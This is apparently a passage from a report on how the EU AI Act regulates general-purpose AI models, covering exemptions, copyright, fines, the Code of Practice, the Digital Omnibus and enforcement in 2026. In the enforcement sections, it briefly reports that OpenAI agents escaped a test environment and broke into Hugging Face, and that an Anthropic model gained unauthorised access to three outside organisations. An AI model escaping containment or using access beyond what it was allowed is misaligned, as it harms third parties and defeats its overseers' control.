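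The Stanford group had proposed in December 2023 to sort models mainly by their demonstrated market impact. That would have measured more directly how far a flaw could spread, which was the Parliament's original worry. But market impact can be seen only after release, and the test is supposed to happen before then.

### Open models, copyright and fines

Providers of open-source models need not write the technical documentation for authorities, write the information for downstream firms or have a representative in the EU, if the licence allows anyone to use, modify and distribute the model and if its parameters, architecture and usage information are public. These exemptions do not apply to models with systemic risk or, under recital 103, to models that a company monetises, for example by selling technical support. Many companies that publish a model's parameters also restrict its use, and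 those models may not qualify. The coalition of open-source organisations had also asked in 2023 for relief from quality management, which the final rules gave to all providers.

Open-source developers still have to comply with both copyright duties, because publishing a model doesn't reveal what it was trained on. Since 2019, EU law has let companies copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining unless the rights holder has opted out. Article 53 requires providers to have a copyright policy for identifying and respecting these opt-outs. According to recital 106, this applies wherever the model was trained, so that no company gains an advantage by training under laxer rules abroad.

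The training-data summary no longer singles out copyrighted works, so providers do not have to determine which works are protected, the difficulty Hacker had raised. They can list their main datasets and describe the remaining sources in prose. But rights holders get less precise information, and recital 108 rules out a work-by-work check by the AI Office.

Under the final Act, the maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Parliament's text had set a lower maximum of 2% or €10 million.

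### Guidelines, code and template

The GPAI duties began to apply on 2 August 2025. Providers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In July 2025, the Commission published three aids to help providers comply.

The Commission's guidelines cover who counts as a provider. As a rough test, they treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate language, or images or video from text. A firm that adapts someone else's model becomes a provider in its own right only if the adaptation uses more than about a third of the original training compute. The Commission explains in its *General FAQ* that it will base its enforcement on the guidelines, although they are not binding because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

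The second aid is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. Independent experts drafted it and missed the legal deadline of 2 May 2025 by about two months. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, the last only for models with systemic risk. Signing is voluntary, and signatories can use the code to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and Aleph Alpha signed in the summer of 2025. Meta declined, arguing that the code went beyond the Act, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Companies that refuse to sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance" to the Commission.

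This arrangement resembles the self-regulation that France, Germany and Italy had proposed, except that the duties exist independently of the code. The code specifies some of what Article 28b left vague, and serves in place of harmonised standards until they are published.

The third aid was the template for the training-data summary, which companies have used unevenly. In August 2026, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported that many developers had published only cursory information or none.

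### The Digital Omnibus

The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act in July 2026 but left the basic duties for GPAI models unchanged. The European Commission's *Article 53*, an official edition that marks the Omnibus's changes, shows none in that article. Elsewhere, the Omnibus mainly delayed the high-risk rules and added two prohibitions. It also gave the AI Office new enforcement powers, according to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 that the office supervise AI systems whose provider also makes the underlying model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT.

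The high-risk rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems such as hiring software, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, 高 (2026) reported for the Chinese business outlet Yicai that providers of generative systems already on sale before August 2026 got until 2 December 2026 to add machine-readable marks to their output. The delay has reversed the original scheme of 2021, in which the Commission wanted to regulate high-risk uses and said almost nothing about models. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine the developer of a model, while a company that builds a hiring tool on that model has more than a year before the high-risk rules apply to it.

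### Enforcement since August 2026

On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order corrective measures and impose fines for breaches of the rules on general-purpose AI models. Stan (2026) reported in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 staff. In July, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Benifei complained that the EU had learned of the attack from a company's blog post.

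The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about Article 55. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told Euractiv that the Commission wanted to know how companies protect their models from theft, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright, including developers that had not published the training-data form. A company that does not answer a request can receive a second one, and then a fine.

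On 11 September Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesman, said it was "high time" for providers to "get their house in order", and that in extreme cases the Commission could restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, notes that the Commission had not previously publicly raised the possibility of a recall over specific incidents.

In October Virkkunen disclosed requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's incidents. An Anthropic model had gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations during testing. The AI Office had found the documents that the two companies volunteered insufficient, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). In November the Commission also asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies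 had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) also describes an open letter in which civil society groups, two MEPs and several researchers urged the EU to use its full powers. They pointed out that the most demanding duties rest on what providers declare about themselves, a problem critics had also raised about Article 28b in 2023, and asked for the capacity to verify those declarations.

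Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic, which could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). No fine under the GPAI rules had been reported by early December 2026.

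A case would have to settle whether the Act covers an accident inside a laboratory. Its definition of a GPAI model excludes models used "before release on the market for research, development and prototyping activities", and legal experts have questioned the AI Office's authority because both incidents happened during tests. But Article 55 expressly covers systemic risks from a model's "development", and the duty to notify the Commission can begin before training is finished. The Commission's case would be strongest if the model was already on the EU market when the test went wrong, and weakest if the company had never released it.
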